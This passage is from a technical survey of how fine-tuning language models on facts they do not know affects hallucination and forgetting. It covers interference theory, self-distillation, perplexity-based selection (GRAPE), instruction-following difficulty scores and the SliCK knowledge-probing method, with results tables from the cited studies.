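| Name-like, two pieces swapped | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Name-like, one piece swapped | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 |

Kaplan and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple model of memory. Each subject x has a key, kₓ, which is the vector that represents it inside the model, and each answer y has an output direction, u_y. The memory W is a sum of products that pair each key with the direction of its answer, and the score for answer y to a question about x is u_yᵀ W kₓ. One training step on a new subject j with answer a changes the score of answer y for an old subject h by:

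Δs_y(h) = η · ⟨u_y, u_a − ū⟩ · ⟨k_j, k_h⟩

Here η is the learning rate, ū is the average output direction under the model's current prediction, and the angle brackets are inner products, which measure how far two vectors point the same way. The middle factor determines how strongly the step pushes towards answer y. The last factor is the overlap between the new subject and the old one. Training the model that Bergadena is in Greece also raises the score of "Greece" for Milan, because the two keys are similar. Once that score exceeds the score of "Italy", the model gets Milan wrong. This is less likely to happen to a fact whose correct answer started with a much higher score than the alternatives.

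When a model learns many new facts, this theory predicts that forgetting rises with the number of facts times their mean squared overlap with the old subject. The prediction holds within each experiment but not across experiments, at least if the similarities in the table are used to measure overlap. The product is above 200,000 for a million random identifiers with a similarity of 0.45, and at most 10,000 for 10,000 name-like places. Yet forgetting was about 4 points with the identifiers and 10.3 with the name-like places. Either the overlap that matters is much smaller for identifiers than their similarity in the table, or the formula leaves something out. Kaplan and colleagues describe the theory as qualitative and use it only to predict orderings.

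Kaplan and colleagues think the difference between names and identifiers is hard to explain purely as a learned habit of guessing, though they don't treat the explanations as mutually exclusive. A student might learn to guess about strings beginning with "Loc_" and still treat ordinary names as before. The graded results are also consistent with a habit, since habits can spread to similar cases.

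Interference doesn't easily explain the losses that Gekhman and colleagues found on untrained relations, although the fact that those losses were smaller gives the theory some support. It also can't explain the drift towards B and C, where the model had no stored answer to damage. Most likely, both processes are real and produce different errors, with habit leading the model to invent answers about unknown subjects and interference causing much of the loss of known facts.

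A third line of evidence suggests how the two could be connected. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) invented people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a field of study. They taught a small Qwen model about some of these people through extra pre-training, so they could control what it knew. Then they fine-tuned it on questions about all four attributes, but the questions about one attribute used people it didn't know. After three epochs, accuracy on that attribute fell by more than half, even for people the model did know.

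The model also gave less attention weight to the person's name when producing the answer and relied more on the surrounding words, such as "What major did … study?" This is close to guessing, since it ignores who the question is about, and it would damage answers the model already knew as well as those it didn't.

The damage also spread more through shared wording than through shared meaning. Dang and colleagues found that performance dropped by 16.6% on reasoning questions with similar wording but a different meaning, and by 6.7% on questions with the same meaning but different wording. Attention can't fully explain the damage, though. In one experiment, they penalized changes to the output of the attention layers, and the model made fewer errors on real-world questions even though its attention to names fell further.

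### Consequences for choosing data

On the habit account, a training example matters for what it teaches the student to do when it doesn't know the answer, so a correct answer can still do harm. For student B, the selector could drop the Tarsenyi pair, cut Tarsenyi's birthplace and year of death, or change the answer to say that they are unknown. Kang and colleagues note that such edits are much harder for long answers than for trivia, because someone has to write a version that leaves out only the unfamiliar parts. Each student also needs a separate version.

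The interference account implies that unknown facts can differ greatly in risk. An obscure part number is probably harmless because it resembles little that the student has stored. Tarsenyi's birthplace is riskier if her name resembles those of other Hungarians the student has stored facts about. A filter based on this account would measure how much new subjects overlap with stored ones and how firmly the student holds the stored facts. Kaplan and colleagues did not build or test such a filter, but they found that facts the small Qwen model recalled under only some prompts lost about 21 points in standard training, compared with 13 for the best-known facts.

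Dang and colleagues' results suggest looking at groups of examples as well. When they replaced some of the known facts about one attribute with unknown ones and kept the rest, accuracy declined gradually until unknown facts dominated. When they removed the known facts, accuracy fell steeply even though there were few unknown ones. A cap on the total share of unknown facts would miss this problem, because a student could know 98% of a dataset and still know none of the answers in a small cluster of questions, say on mosses.

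Strict filtering can also hurt accuracy. In Kaplan and colleagues' experiments, training only on the best-known facts cut accuracy on barely recallable ones from around 16% to 4 or 5%, and Gekhman and colleagues got better results when their data included partly known facts. Even so, some developers already match examples to what the student model knows from pre-training. Gekhman and colleagues report that Meta included a step for this in the instruction tuning of its Llama 3 models.

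### Changing the training instead

A developer can also keep the same data and change the training. The simplest option is to stop training early, before the student has fitted many unknown facts. Gekhman and colleagues warn that this may work less well on a mixture of many tasks, because each task can have a different best stopping point.

Kaplan and colleagues' main remedy is self-distillation, which penalizes the student for moving away from its own earlier predictions. They train briefly, freeze a copy of the model as a "teacher", and continue with a loss that has an extra term:

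L(θ) = L_SFT(θ) + λ · KL(p_teacher ‖ p_θ)

The KL term measures how far the student's predicted probabilities have moved from the teacher's, averaged over tokens, and λ sets its weight. With λ at 1, the drop in accuracy on held-out facts shrank from about 15 points to 2, and the student still learned 93.4% of the new facts, compared with 94.6% under standard training. Penalizing changes to the model's weights helped far less, with held-out accuracy at about 80 to 83%, compared with 91% for self-distillation.

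Most of the penalty's benefit comes from applying it to the tokens the teacher rates most probable. In a test with 10,000 name-like places, Kaplan and colleagues found a loss of about 3 points when they applied the penalty only to the teacher's 76 most probable tokens at each position. With 76 random tokens, the loss was about 10 points, no better than standard training. This fits the interference account, since the answers that compete with "Italy" for Milan are among the likely tokens.

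If the developer doesn't want the student to learn new facts, an even simpler method is to update only the attention layers and freeze the rest. With this method, the small Qwen model learned 1% of the unknown facts, kept 93.1% of the held-out ones and still mastered the question format. The method may not carry over directly to larger models. For the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, Kaplan and colleagues report that restricting updates to the attention block was not enough, and that they had to update only one of its weight matrices.

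They also tried both remedies in the Alpaca experiment described earlier, training the small Qwen model for five epochs. Both remedies used the raw data, without labels for what the model knew. After each epoch, they tested whether the model could still answer 229 factual questions that it had known well.

| Training | Held-out facts correct at the end | Change from peak (points) | AlpacaEval at epoch 4 |
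|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SFT | 79.5% | −7.4 | 50.5% |
| Self-distillation | 85.2% | −1.7 | 52.3% |
| Attention layers only | 86.0% | −0.9 | 47.2% |

All three rows have the same peak, 86.9%, which standard SFT reached after three epochs. Stopping there would have preserved the facts slightly better than either remedy, although Kaplan and colleagues chose the fourth epoch because it gave better instruction following. Self-distillation ended only 13 questions ahead of standard SFT. Its lead on AlpacaEval, which used 200 instructions, is about as large as the variation between repeated tests of the same base model. The result is encouraging for Alpaca, but it would be more convincing with more questions and a larger student.

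Dang and colleagues address this by changing the order of the data. They trained a model on unknown facts first and known facts last, with known facts making up 20% of the total. Its accuracy came close to that of a model trained only on known facts, and was much better than when the same examples were in random order. Using only 5% known facts also helped. This method still requires some facts that the student knows, but it doesn't require checking whether the student knows every claim in the dataset. Other methods change the training objective. *PRISM* (2026) describes one called SEAL, which lets a model abstain from learning targets that don't match its knowledge.

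Self-distillation and attention-only training are attractive because a developer can use them without first finding out what the student knows. But Kaplan and colleagues tested them on facts that the student had known well, which are the facts that interference damages. They didn't test whether a student trained this way would stop inventing birthplaces for botanists it has no knowledge of. The best evidence on that problem is still the TriviaQA experiment, where "I don't know" worked only when attached to questions that the student couldn't answer.

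## What do perplexity and instruction-following difficulty measure?

A developer can compute perplexity and instruction-following difficulty (IFD) by running the student once or twice over each target answer and recording its loss on every token. Both scores take the student into account when selecting data, and they require less compute than testing it on one question after another. In long answers, neither score reliably reveals which facts the student lacks, even though a student that lacks a fact gives a low probability to the words that state it.

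### Perplexity

The perplexity of a target answer is the exponential of the student's average loss per token:

PPL(y | x) = exp( L(x, y; θ) / T )

L is the SFT loss, and T is the number of tokens in the answer. If the student gives every token a probability of 1, the perplexity is 1. If it gives every token 0.5, the perplexity is 2, equivalent to a choice between two equally likely tokens at each step. Dividing by T matters because every extra token lowers the probability of the whole answer, so ranking by total probability would mostly favor short answers.

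Zhang, Dai and Peng (2025), in *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit*, turned this into a selection method called GRAPE. Many public datasets share instructions but have different answers, so for each instruction the developer gathers all the available answers, computes each one's probability under the base model, and keeps the most probable. The developer then trains the model on the selected answers with ordinary SFT. *The Signal is in the Steps* (2025) describes the score as the average log probability per token, which ranks answers the same way perplexity does.

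The reasoning behind GRAPE is that a base model learns its abilities from a vast amount of text, while an SFT dataset is tiny by comparison. Training on answers far from what the model would write may distort those abilities, and closer answers should do less damage. Zhang and colleagues borrowed the idea from reinforcement learning, where models tend to learn better from outputs that resemble their own.

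The researchers first tested GRAPE on about 80,800 coding, mathematics and logic instructions from a dataset called UltraInteract. Six larger models wrote additional answers, and the researchers removed any answers that reached a wrong result. GRAPE then kept as many answers per instruction as the original dataset had. The table gives each student's average over nine coding and mathematics scores after one epoch of training.

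| Student | Original answers | Answers from Llama 3.1 405B only | Three times as many answers, chosen at random | GRAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 32.7 | 32.7 | 32.7 | 36.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.8 | 38.8 | 31.7 | 41.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 20.3 | 18.9 | 19.0 | 24.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 45.1 | 42.9 | 39.4 | 56.7 |

Llama 3.1 405B was the strongest of the six writers, yet every student did better with GRAPE's mixture. But Qwen's gain over the original answers may be inflated. Two of the nine scores behind its 45.1 are identical to those of the much weaker Llama 3.2 3B, which looks like a copying error.

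A second experiment used only existing data, from the open model families Tülu 3 and OLMo 2. It covered 350,400 instructions with at least two different answers. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 35.9 after training on the most probable answer to each instruction, 32.8 with a random answer and 30.8 with the least probable one. (The results label this last row "Highest", presumably meaning highest perplexity.) Training on all 1.03 million answers gave 34.2. Mistral and Qwen also did best with the most probable answers and worst with the least probable.

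Results on individual benchmarks suggest that fit has more to do with skill and manner than with facts. Training Llama on the most probable answers instead of the least probable raised its score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 22.9 to 32.1, but raised its score on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, only from 63.2 to 64.5. With answers from a third collection, GRAPE beat random selection on TruthfulQA by 1.2 to 1.7 points, depending on the student. None of these benchmarks tests whether a student has begun to invent facts such as birthplaces.

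Some of the improvement in manner is probably due to longer answers. Llama's win rate on AlpacaEval was 4.4 points higher after training on answers selected by GRAPE than on random ones, but only 2.0 points higher on the version that corrects for length. The other two students show the same pattern to a lesser degree.

### The limits of fit

Fit seems to be useful for choosing among good answers from sources other than the student, where some other process has already ensured that the student has something to learn. Zhang and colleagues tried answers close to what the student could have written itself, taking them from an already fine-tuned version of each base model. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 29.4 with these answers, compared with 36.8 with the original dataset, and two other students also did worse. The researchers attribute this to a lack of variety.

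Variety among the answers to each instruction also matters. Mistral averaged 29.8 when trained on only one original answer per instruction, the one closest to its own predictions, and 32.7 when trained on all 280,000 original answers.

The explanation for GRAPE's success is also less certain than the success itself. If well-fitting answers disturb the base model less, its parameters should move less during training. Zhang and colleagues found that they moved a shorter distance with GRAPE than with the least probable answers for all three students tested, but the difference was less than 0.5% in every case (8.196 compared with 8.202 for Llama). This is weak support for the explanation, although total distance could miss important differences, since two updates of equal size can have very different effects.

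Other work has also found perplexity under the base model informative, at least for comparing whole datasets. *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape* (2025) found that datasets with lower perplexity gave better results for many models and tasks, and that perplexity predicted results better than answer length or topic similarity did. Results for reasoning data are more mixed. *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning* (2026) reports that the most probable answers are not best for every student, and *Don't Discard Your Rollouts* (2026) found that GRAPE slightly beat selection by the teacher's probabilities in mathematics but not in coding.

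### Instruction-following difficulty

The older of the two scores points the other way. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *From Quantity to Quality*, wanted to find the examples that a student would find hard, on the theory that easy ones have little to teach it. A high loss wouldn't do as a measure, because some answers are hard to predict whatever the instruction. They therefore divided the student's average loss on the answer given the instruction by its average loss on the answer alone:

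IFD(x, y) = s(y | x) / s(y)

A score of 0.5 means that the instruction halves the loss on the answer. A score close to 1 means that it barely helps, which Li and colleagues take to mean that the instruction is hard. A score above 1 means that the instruction makes the answer less predictable, which they take as a sign that the instruction and answer don't match.

They justify dividing by arguing that loss alone was a reasonable measure of difficulty when models had to learn both knowledge and instruction following during fine-tuning. Current models, they say, have learned most of their knowledge in pre-training and need only learn to follow instructions. This assumption fits student A in the Tarsenyi example but not student B.

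Li and colleagues sorted the instructions into 100 clusters, took ten from each, and trained the base model on these 1,000 examples for one epoch to give it some experience of instructions. They then used this briefly trained model to score every pair in the dataset. Finally, they discarded pairs that scored 1 or more and trained the final model on the highest-scoring pairs that remained.

They tried this with the first LLaMA model, at 7 billion parameters, on Alpaca and on WizardLM, a set of 70,000 more complex instructions. By now the results are mainly of historical interest:

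| Training data | Average of four benchmarks | MMLU (one of the four) | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, all | 50.21 | 41.73 | 26.46 |
| Alpaca, top 5% | 52.06 | 36.51 | 34.74 |
| WizardLM, all | 52.79 | 37.75 | 61.99 |
| WizardLM, top 10% | 51.59 | 33.08 | 61.44 |

Three human judges compared a model trained on 5% of the Alpaca data with one trained on all of it, using 100 instructions. By majority vote, the 5% model won 49 and lost 26. With WizardLM the vote was close, at 37 to 31, and the model trained on selected data did slightly worse on both summary measures. MMLU scores fell by about five points in both cases. Selecting by IFD may not have caused the drop, since Chen and colleagues also saw MMLU scores fall with small random subsets, but these results are no evidence that it protects knowledge.

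Li and colleagues also ran controls on Alpaca. Random subsets of the same size did worse than the full dataset. So did pairs chosen for a high loss on the answer given the instruction, which shows that dividing by the loss on the answer alone, as IFD does, improves the selection. Pairs with low IFD did worst. Training the model briefly before scoring also helped, although 300 examples were enough, and the top 10% by IFD beat the full dataset even without this training.

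IFD largely measures how much of the answer the instruction determines, so "difficulty" is a somewhat misleading name. The kinds of instruction at each end of the ranking show this fairly clearly. The most common requests in the top 5% were to write a story, generate a story and generate a list, while those in the bottom 5% were to rewrite, edit or change a sentence. A request to correct a sentence contains nearly all of the answer, so seeing it makes the answer far easier to predict. A request for a story leaves almost everything open, and after a sentence or two, the text so far predicts what comes next better than the instruction does.

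Later papers usually divide perplexities instead of losses, which can reverse a ranking. Suppose the instruction lowers the average loss on one answer from 0.4 to 0.2, and on another from 2.5 to 2.0. The ratios of losses are 0.5 and 0.8, so the second pair looks harder, but the ratios of perplexities are 0.82 and 0.61, which makes the first pair look harder.

### Probable answers and hard instructions

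GRAPE keeps answers that are probable under the student model, while IFD keeps pairs that are hard for it. Both can report gains mainly because they choose between different things. GRAPE holds the instructions fixed and chooses among answers. IFD compares whole instruction-answer pairs, and since most datasets have one answer per instruction, it in effect chooses which instructions to train on. Zhang and colleagues also draw this distinction. A dataset could therefore combine instructions that are hard for the student with answers that are probable under it.

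Perplexity is much less useful for choosing instructions. Sorting a mixed dataset by perplexity probably puts short corrections at one end and garbled or peculiar text at the other, and developers want neither. In one test, a model trained on 5% of Alpaca chosen by perplexity lost to the full-data model far more often than a model trained on a random 5% did.

The two rules can still conflict if a developer applies both to the same pairs. For example, two answers to the same question might each have a loss of 1.5 without the instruction, but losses of 0.6 and 1.2 with it. GRAPE keeps the first because it is more probable. Their IFD scores are 0.4 and 0.8, so IFD ranks the second higher.

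### How much does IFD depend on the student?

IFD is defined as a student-relative score, since both losses come from the student. *Superfiltering* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested how much the choice of scoring model matters. It scored three datasets with GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model from 2019, and compared the rankings with those of Llama 2 7B, the intended student.

| Dataset | Rank correlation of IFD scores | Shared pairs in the top 5% | Shared pairs in the top 15% |
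|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 0.68 | 28% | 49% |
| Alpaca with answers by GPT-4 | 0.79 | 24% | 51% |
| WizardLM | 0.80 | 42% | 61% |

The correlations are high (1 would mean identical rankings), and the overlaps are well above the 5% and 15% expected by chance. But a developer who wants the top 5% will get mostly different examples depending on which model scores the data.

Those differences affect the trained model. Li and colleagues had GPT-4 compare models on 218 instructions and computed a winning score, which is 1 plus the share of wins minus the share of losses. Against a model trained on all of Alpaca, models trained on data selected with GPT-2 scored between 1.10 and 1.19, depending on the amount of data. Models trained on data selected with Llama 2's own scores reached 1.29 to 1.33. In a direct comparison at 10% of the data, the model trained on the GPT-2 selection had about 52 more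 losses than wins. However, GPT-2 was faster, scoring the dataset in 8 minutes, while Llama 2 took 161.

A filter model that resembles the student more closely doesn't necessarily work better. GPT-Neo, with 1.3 billion parameters, had an agreement of 0.80 with Llama 2 on Alpaca, higher than GPT-2 had, but its selections scored about the same as GPT-2's. The comparison used one judge and 218 instructions, so small differences don't mean much, but the gap between the student's own scores and the other models' is harder to dismiss.

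So IFD has a large component that different models share and a smaller, student-specific one that appears to be useful. Li and colleagues suggest that models agree because they train on similar text. The agreement also shows in the kinds of task that score highest, as "write a story" appears 119 times in Llama 2's top 5% and 117 times in GPT-2's.

The agreement also suggests that IFD mostly measures something other than missing facts. GPT-2 must have learned far fewer facts than Llama 2 7B. If missing facts strongly influenced IFD, the two models' scores should differ greatly on which pairs are hard, and they mostly don't. This isn't proof, because Alpaca may contain few facts that only the larger model has learned.

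Many later papers use "IFD" to mean the version computed with GPT-2, which is an absolute score. When such a paper reports that a new method beats IFD, the baseline is usually not IFD computed with the student model. One exception is *Reference-Grounded Data Curation for Instruction-Following Thai-English Machine Translation* (2026), which computes the score with the base model to be fine-tuned, to measure how difficult the data is for that model.

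### Refinements

Fu and colleagues, whose T-SHIRT method also scores data with GPT-2, looked at IFD token by token. Let Δₜ be the change in the log probability of token t when the model sees the instruction. The perplexity version of the score is then

IFD(x, y) = exp( −(1/T) Σₜ Δₜ )

A pair can therefore score high even when no token in the answer depends much on the instruction. If the instruction raises the log probability of every token by just 0.01, the score is 0.99, nearly the highest a pair can have without being discarded. Fu and colleagues found that in the GPT-4 version of Alpaca, the instruction changes the log probability of about 22% of answer tokens by 0.01 or less for GPT-2, and about 28% for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. In their example, once an answer has mentioned a famous scientist called Albert, a model will predict "Einstein" whatever the question was.

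The score is also sensitive to wording. In a request for the average of four numbers, replacing "average" with "mean" made the score drop sharply, though the task was the same.

T-SHIRT addresses both problems. It averages Δₜ only over the 50% or 75% of tokens in the dataset that change most. It then adds small random noise to the model's internal representation of each pair 30 times, and favors pairs whose noisy copies score high on average and vary little. Trained on 5% of the data, Llama 3.1 8B averaged up to 47.7 over eight benchmarks, compared with 46.9 for ordinary IFD. Qwen2.5 7B reached 57.6, compared with 56.8.

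These improvements are real but modest. In the same results, choosing the longest answers gave 46.8 and 56.9, about the same as IFD. That fits the explanation above, since most tokens in a long answer follow from earlier parts of the answer and the instruction matters less. Much of the benefit of selecting by IFD may therefore come from length.

Han and Huang (2026), in *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, move further from the original idea by measuring how much an example reduces the difficulty of other examples. For each candidate, they find 32 pairs with similar instructions, sort these into five groups, and take the most complex pair from each group as a probe. They compute the IFD of each probe twice, once as usual and once with the candidate in the prompt as a worked example. The drop in IFD is the candidate's influence on that probe. They give more weight to probes that are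 less similar to the candidate, and a final check keeps near-duplicates out of the selection.

Their abstract states that difficulty correlates negatively with influence, but in their own figures the rank correlation is positive, at 0.39 on the GPT-4 version of Alpaca and 0.26 on WizardLM. The hardest examples are not especially influential, however. On Alpaca, only 10% of the pairs in the top tenth for difficulty were also in the top tenth for influence, which is what chance would produce. On WizardLM, 14% were. My guess is that a very high IFD may often mean that an answer has little to do with its instruction, which would make it a poor example for anything else. That would explain why difficulty and influence rise together over most of the range but not at the top.

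Influence hardly beats IFD as a way of selecting data. With 10% of the data, Han and Huang's method had a higher winning score than IFD in three of four settings, by 0.013 to 0.017, and a lower one in the fourth by the same amount. It needs 16 runs of the model per example, while IFD needs two. The steps that keep the probes and the final selection varied seem to matter more than the influence score itself. Removing either step put the method below IFD in all four settings, even though the IFD baseline has no such step.

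Han and Huang's most awkward result is on IFEval, which tests instructions that a program can check. Training on the full dataset beat every selection method in all four settings. On the GPT-4 version of Alpaca, selecting the top 10% of examples by instruction-following difficulty (IFD) made Llama 3.1 8B worse at following these instructions. It scored 42.3, compared with 48.8 when trained on all the data. Han and Huang conclude that following precise instructions depends more on the amount of data than its quality.

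### One unknown fact in a hundred tokens

A student-relative score need not measure what a student knows, even as a side effect, and none of this work was intended to measure that. In an invented example, answer A has 100 tokens. The student predicts 97 of them easily, with a loss of 0.5 each. The other three state a fact that the student doesn't know, and each has a loss of 6. Answer B also has 100 tokens and contains nothing that the student doesn't know, but its phrasing is odd, so every token has a loss of 0.9. Without the instruction, the average loss would be 1.0 for A and 2.0 for B.

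| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Includes an unknown fact | All known |
| Average loss with the instruction | 0.665 | 0.9 |
| Perplexity | 1.94 | 2.46 |
| Average loss without the instruction | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| IFD | 0.665 | 0.45 |

Both rules favor A. It has the lower perplexity, so GRAPE would keep it, and it has the higher IFD, which is still below 1. Dividing perplexities instead of losses gives 0.72 and 0.33, which leads to the same choice.

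The unknown fact raises A's perplexity to 1.94. If the student had known it, with a loss of 0.5 on those three tokens as well, A's perplexity would have been 1.65. But B's odd phrasing raises perplexity more, because it affects every token. It would take eight unknown tokens at a loss of 6 to raise A's average loss above B's. The effect of an unknown fact also shrinks as the answer gets longer. In an answer of 1,000 tokens, the same three would raise the average loss by less than 0.02.

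Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, prove a related result for a simpler task, copying a string of zeros and ones. If a model of a common type can confidently copy every longer stretch of some sequence, it must copy some other strings wrongly, even though their perplexity is almost as low. They tested this with Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, using a long row of zeros and the same row with a 1 at the end. As the row grew, the model's chance of getting the last digit right collapsed, while the perplexities of the two strings drew closer together. One wrong birthplace in a long biography is a similar case, because the error is a small part of the text.

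IFD has a deeper problem than averaging. In the Tarsenyi biography, the answer has already given her name by the time the student reaches the word "Szeged", so the question "Who was Ilona Tarsenyi?" adds nothing. Student A's loss on the word is about 0.51 with or without the question, and student B's is about 6.2 either way. Δₜ is close to zero for both students, so the word affects the perplexity version of IFD in the same way whether or not the student knows the fact. T-SHIRT would probably drop the word from the calculation because the instruction doesn't affect it.

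The version that divides losses does distinguish the two students, but unhelpfully, because it rates the pair as slightly more attractive for student B, which lacks the fact. If the rest of the answer has a total loss of 50 with the instruction and 100 without it, the ratio is 0.5. Adding student A's 0.51 to both totals leaves the ratio almost unchanged, while adding student B's 6.2 to both raises it to 0.53.

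The effect is no longer slight with short factual questions. If the instruction is "Where was Ilona Tarsenyi born?" and the whole answer is "Szeged", the question helps student A predict the answer much more than it helps student B. If both have a loss of 9.9 on the word without the question, the IFD is 0.05 for A and 0.63 for B. A developer who keeps examples with high scores would therefore train B on the fact and leave it out for A, whereas the experiments by Gekhman and colleagues suggest training A on it and leaving it out for B.

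Perplexity is a much better indicator here because the answer contains only the fact. It is about 1.7 for student A and nearly 500 for student B. GRAPE still couldn't use this difference to protect B, since it has to keep one answer to each question and every correct answer names Szeged. GRAPE would help only where one candidate leaves out the birthplace, as the shorter version of the biography does, and then only if the wording of that version didn't raise its perplexity too much.

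A developer could look for the tokens with the highest loss in an answer instead of averaging the loss over all of them. For student B, that would flag "Szeged" and "1962", but also any unexpected adjective, an unusual name for a familiar thing, and the first word of a sentence that could have begun in a dozen ways. It would also flag known facts in an unfamiliar format, like the capitals in Jang and colleagues' lists. High loss on a token shows that the student expected something else, but not whether the student would have answered a plain question correctly.

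## How can one test whether a model knows a fact?

The most direct way to find out whether student B knows Tarsenyi's birthplace is to ask it, "Where was Ilona Tarsenyi born?", and compare the reply with "Szeged". A reply of one or two words contains only the fact, so odd phrasing can't distort the result as it can distort perplexity. But a single reply is weak evidence, because the student may name Szeged by luck, or may know the town but answer wrongly because of the prompt's wording. A usable test has to repeat the question under varied conditions, with a rule for how many right answers are enough.

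### SliCK

Gekhman and colleagues built such a test to label the Wikidata questions in their fine-tuning experiments. They call it SliCK, for Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge. For each question, it works like this:

1. Write a prompt with four other questions of the same kind and their correct answers, followed by the question to be tested. If the question is about someone's occupation, so are all four examples. They show the base model what form of answer to give.
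2. Record the greedy answer, which the model produces by always choosing the most probable next token.
3. Record 16 more answers, sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which lets less probable tokens through some of the time.
4. Repeat with nine other random sets of four examples, because the choice of examples affects the answer. This gives 10 greedy answers and 160 sampled ones.
5. Count an answer as correct only if it matches the reference answer exactly.

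The category depends on which of the 170 answers are correct. The examples below come from PaLM 2-S, and the last column gives each category's share of the 81,700 training questions.

| Category | Rule | Question (correct answer) | Some of the model's answers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Every greedy answer is correct | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | Ernest Holmes | 24% |
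| MaybeKnown | Some greedy answers are correct | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | Belmopan, Punta Gorda | 25% |
| WeaklyKnown | Only sampled answers are ever correct | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (journalist) | Greedy: film director, actor. Sampled: musician, journalist | 17% |
| Unknown | No answer is correct | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington, Texas | 34% |

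Exact matching rejects some good answers. Gekhman and colleagues checked 100 rejected answers and found that 90 were wrong, 6 were paraphrases of the right answer, and 4 were more or less specific than the reference. Some questions are also ambiguous. More than one place is called Benedict, so a model could know about the one in Hubbard County and still answer about another.

Lucky guesses are a bigger worry. When there are few plausible answers, a model can sometimes guess the right one without any association with the fact, so Gekhman and colleagues are too generous in treating an occasional right answer as proof of such an association. Suppose student B knows only that Tarsenyi was Hungarian, and spreads its guesses evenly over 20 towns, including the correct one, Szeged. Each sample then has a 5% chance of naming Szeged, and the chance that all 160 samples miss it is about 0.03%. SliCK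 would almost certainly classify the birthplace as WeaklyKnown.

Greedy answers can also mislead, because a model that answers "United States" whenever it is asked for a film's country of origin would score HighlyKnown on every American film. Only 5% of the questions about which country a place is in were classified as Unknown, compared with 53% of the questions about where a person was born. Guessing may explain some of that gap, though models probably do know more about countries than about birthplaces.

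### Checking the labels

There is no list of what PaLM 2-S knows, so Gekhman and colleagues checked their labels indirectly. If a fact is truly unknown, the model should still get it wrong after fine-tuning on other facts. They fine-tuned the model on five training sets, and none of the models answered more than 3.2% of the Unknown test questions correctly. At the best stopping point, the highest figure was 1.8%. When they used fewer than ten sets of examples to label each question, the models answered more of the supposedly unknown questions correctly, so repeating a question across prompts makes the Unknown label more reliable.

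Gekhman and colleagues also compared SliCK with P(True), a score that takes much less compute. Kadavath and colleagues introduced it in 2022 for evaluating a model's own answers. The prompt contains a question and a proposed answer, and asks whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false. P(True) is the probability the model gives to "true". Gekhman and colleagues used the reference answer as the proposed answer, and treated a low score as a sign that the model didn't know the fact.

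They set the threshold for P(True) so that both methods labelled the same share of test questions as unknown. After fine-tuning, the model correctly answered far more of the questions labelled unknown by P(True) than of those labelled unknown by SliCK, so it had rated as doubtful many answers that it could supply when asked. The researchers call this comparison preliminary, and it somewhat favors SliCK, because SliCK and the test after fine-tuning both measure whether the model can produce an answer, while P(True) measures whether it recognizes one.

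### Degrees of knowing

Gekhman and colleagues tested whether the best training set contains only the facts the model knows best, as would presumably be the case if knowing were all or nothing. They trained on questions from a single category at a time, and on a set with the natural mixture of all four. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the first three columns of results taken from the best stopping point.

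| Training set | All test questions | HighlyKnown test questions | MaybeKnown test questions | All test questions after 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5 | 98.7 | 60.1 | 40.0 |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6 | 98.4 | 69.9 | 43.2 |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2 | 95.0 | 59.2 | 35.4 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 95.6 | 52.9 | 25.8 |
| Natural mixture | 43.5 | 98.0 | 67.6 | 41.8 |

Training on MaybeKnown facts gave the best result. Its lead over training on HighlyKnown facts comes mostly from the MaybeKnown test questions, where accuracy was almost 10 points higher, while accuracy on the HighlyKnown questions was barely lower. A plausible reason is that training on facts the model recalls under any prompt gives it no practice in recalling facts it recalls less reliably.

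The last row is less encouraging for building a filter. At the best stopping point, the MaybeKnown set beat the natural mixture by only 0.1 points, even though selecting it took 170 answers per question. The advantage grew to 1.4 points only after 50 epochs, far longer than a developer would normally train.

Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, found the same pattern in Llama models. They had each model complete each fact in 21 templates, ten times per template, and sorted the facts into five levels by the proportion of correct completions. They then trained LLaMA-3-8B for one epoch on 1,920 facts from a single level.

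| Correct completions before training | Average accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| None | 45.5% |
| Up to 25% | 52.7% |
| 25–50% | 57.5% |
| 50–75% | 55.2% |
| Over 75% | 53.9% |

The average weights the five levels of test questions equally, so these figures aren't comparable with those of Gekhman and colleagues. The middle level was also best for the 70-billion-parameter model, and for both models on topics the training data didn't cover.

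The detailed results suggest why training on facts from the middle level works best on average. On the topics covered in training, the model trained on facts of a given level scored highest on test questions of that level, for both model sizes. On other topics, this held in seven cases out of ten. Training on middle-level facts never does badly on questions at either end, so its average score is higher. A developer whose users mostly ask about obscure subjects might therefore want less familiar training facts than one whose users ask about famous ones, as long as the student can recall those facts at least some of the time.

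SliCK's categories also depend on how many prompts one uses. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan and colleagues used 20 prompts with three examples each, while Gekhman and colleagues used ten prompts with four. If a model has a 95% chance of answering correctly on each prompt, and the prompts are independent, it will get all of them right 60% of the time with ten prompts but only 36% of the time with 20. So "HighlyKnown" doesn't mean quite the same thing in the two papers. Using more prompts also produces more lucky or rare correct answers, which shrinks the Unknown category. Ye and colleagues' proportions don't shift in this way, since extra attempts only make the estimate more precise.

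### Stored but not recalled

SliCK doesn't distinguish between facts the model never learned and facts it learned but can't retrieve. The fictional capitals in Jang and colleagues' experiment were of the second kind, since the model could supply them only in the sentence form it had trained on. Calderon and colleagues separate the two kinds by testing with and without a Wikipedia passage.

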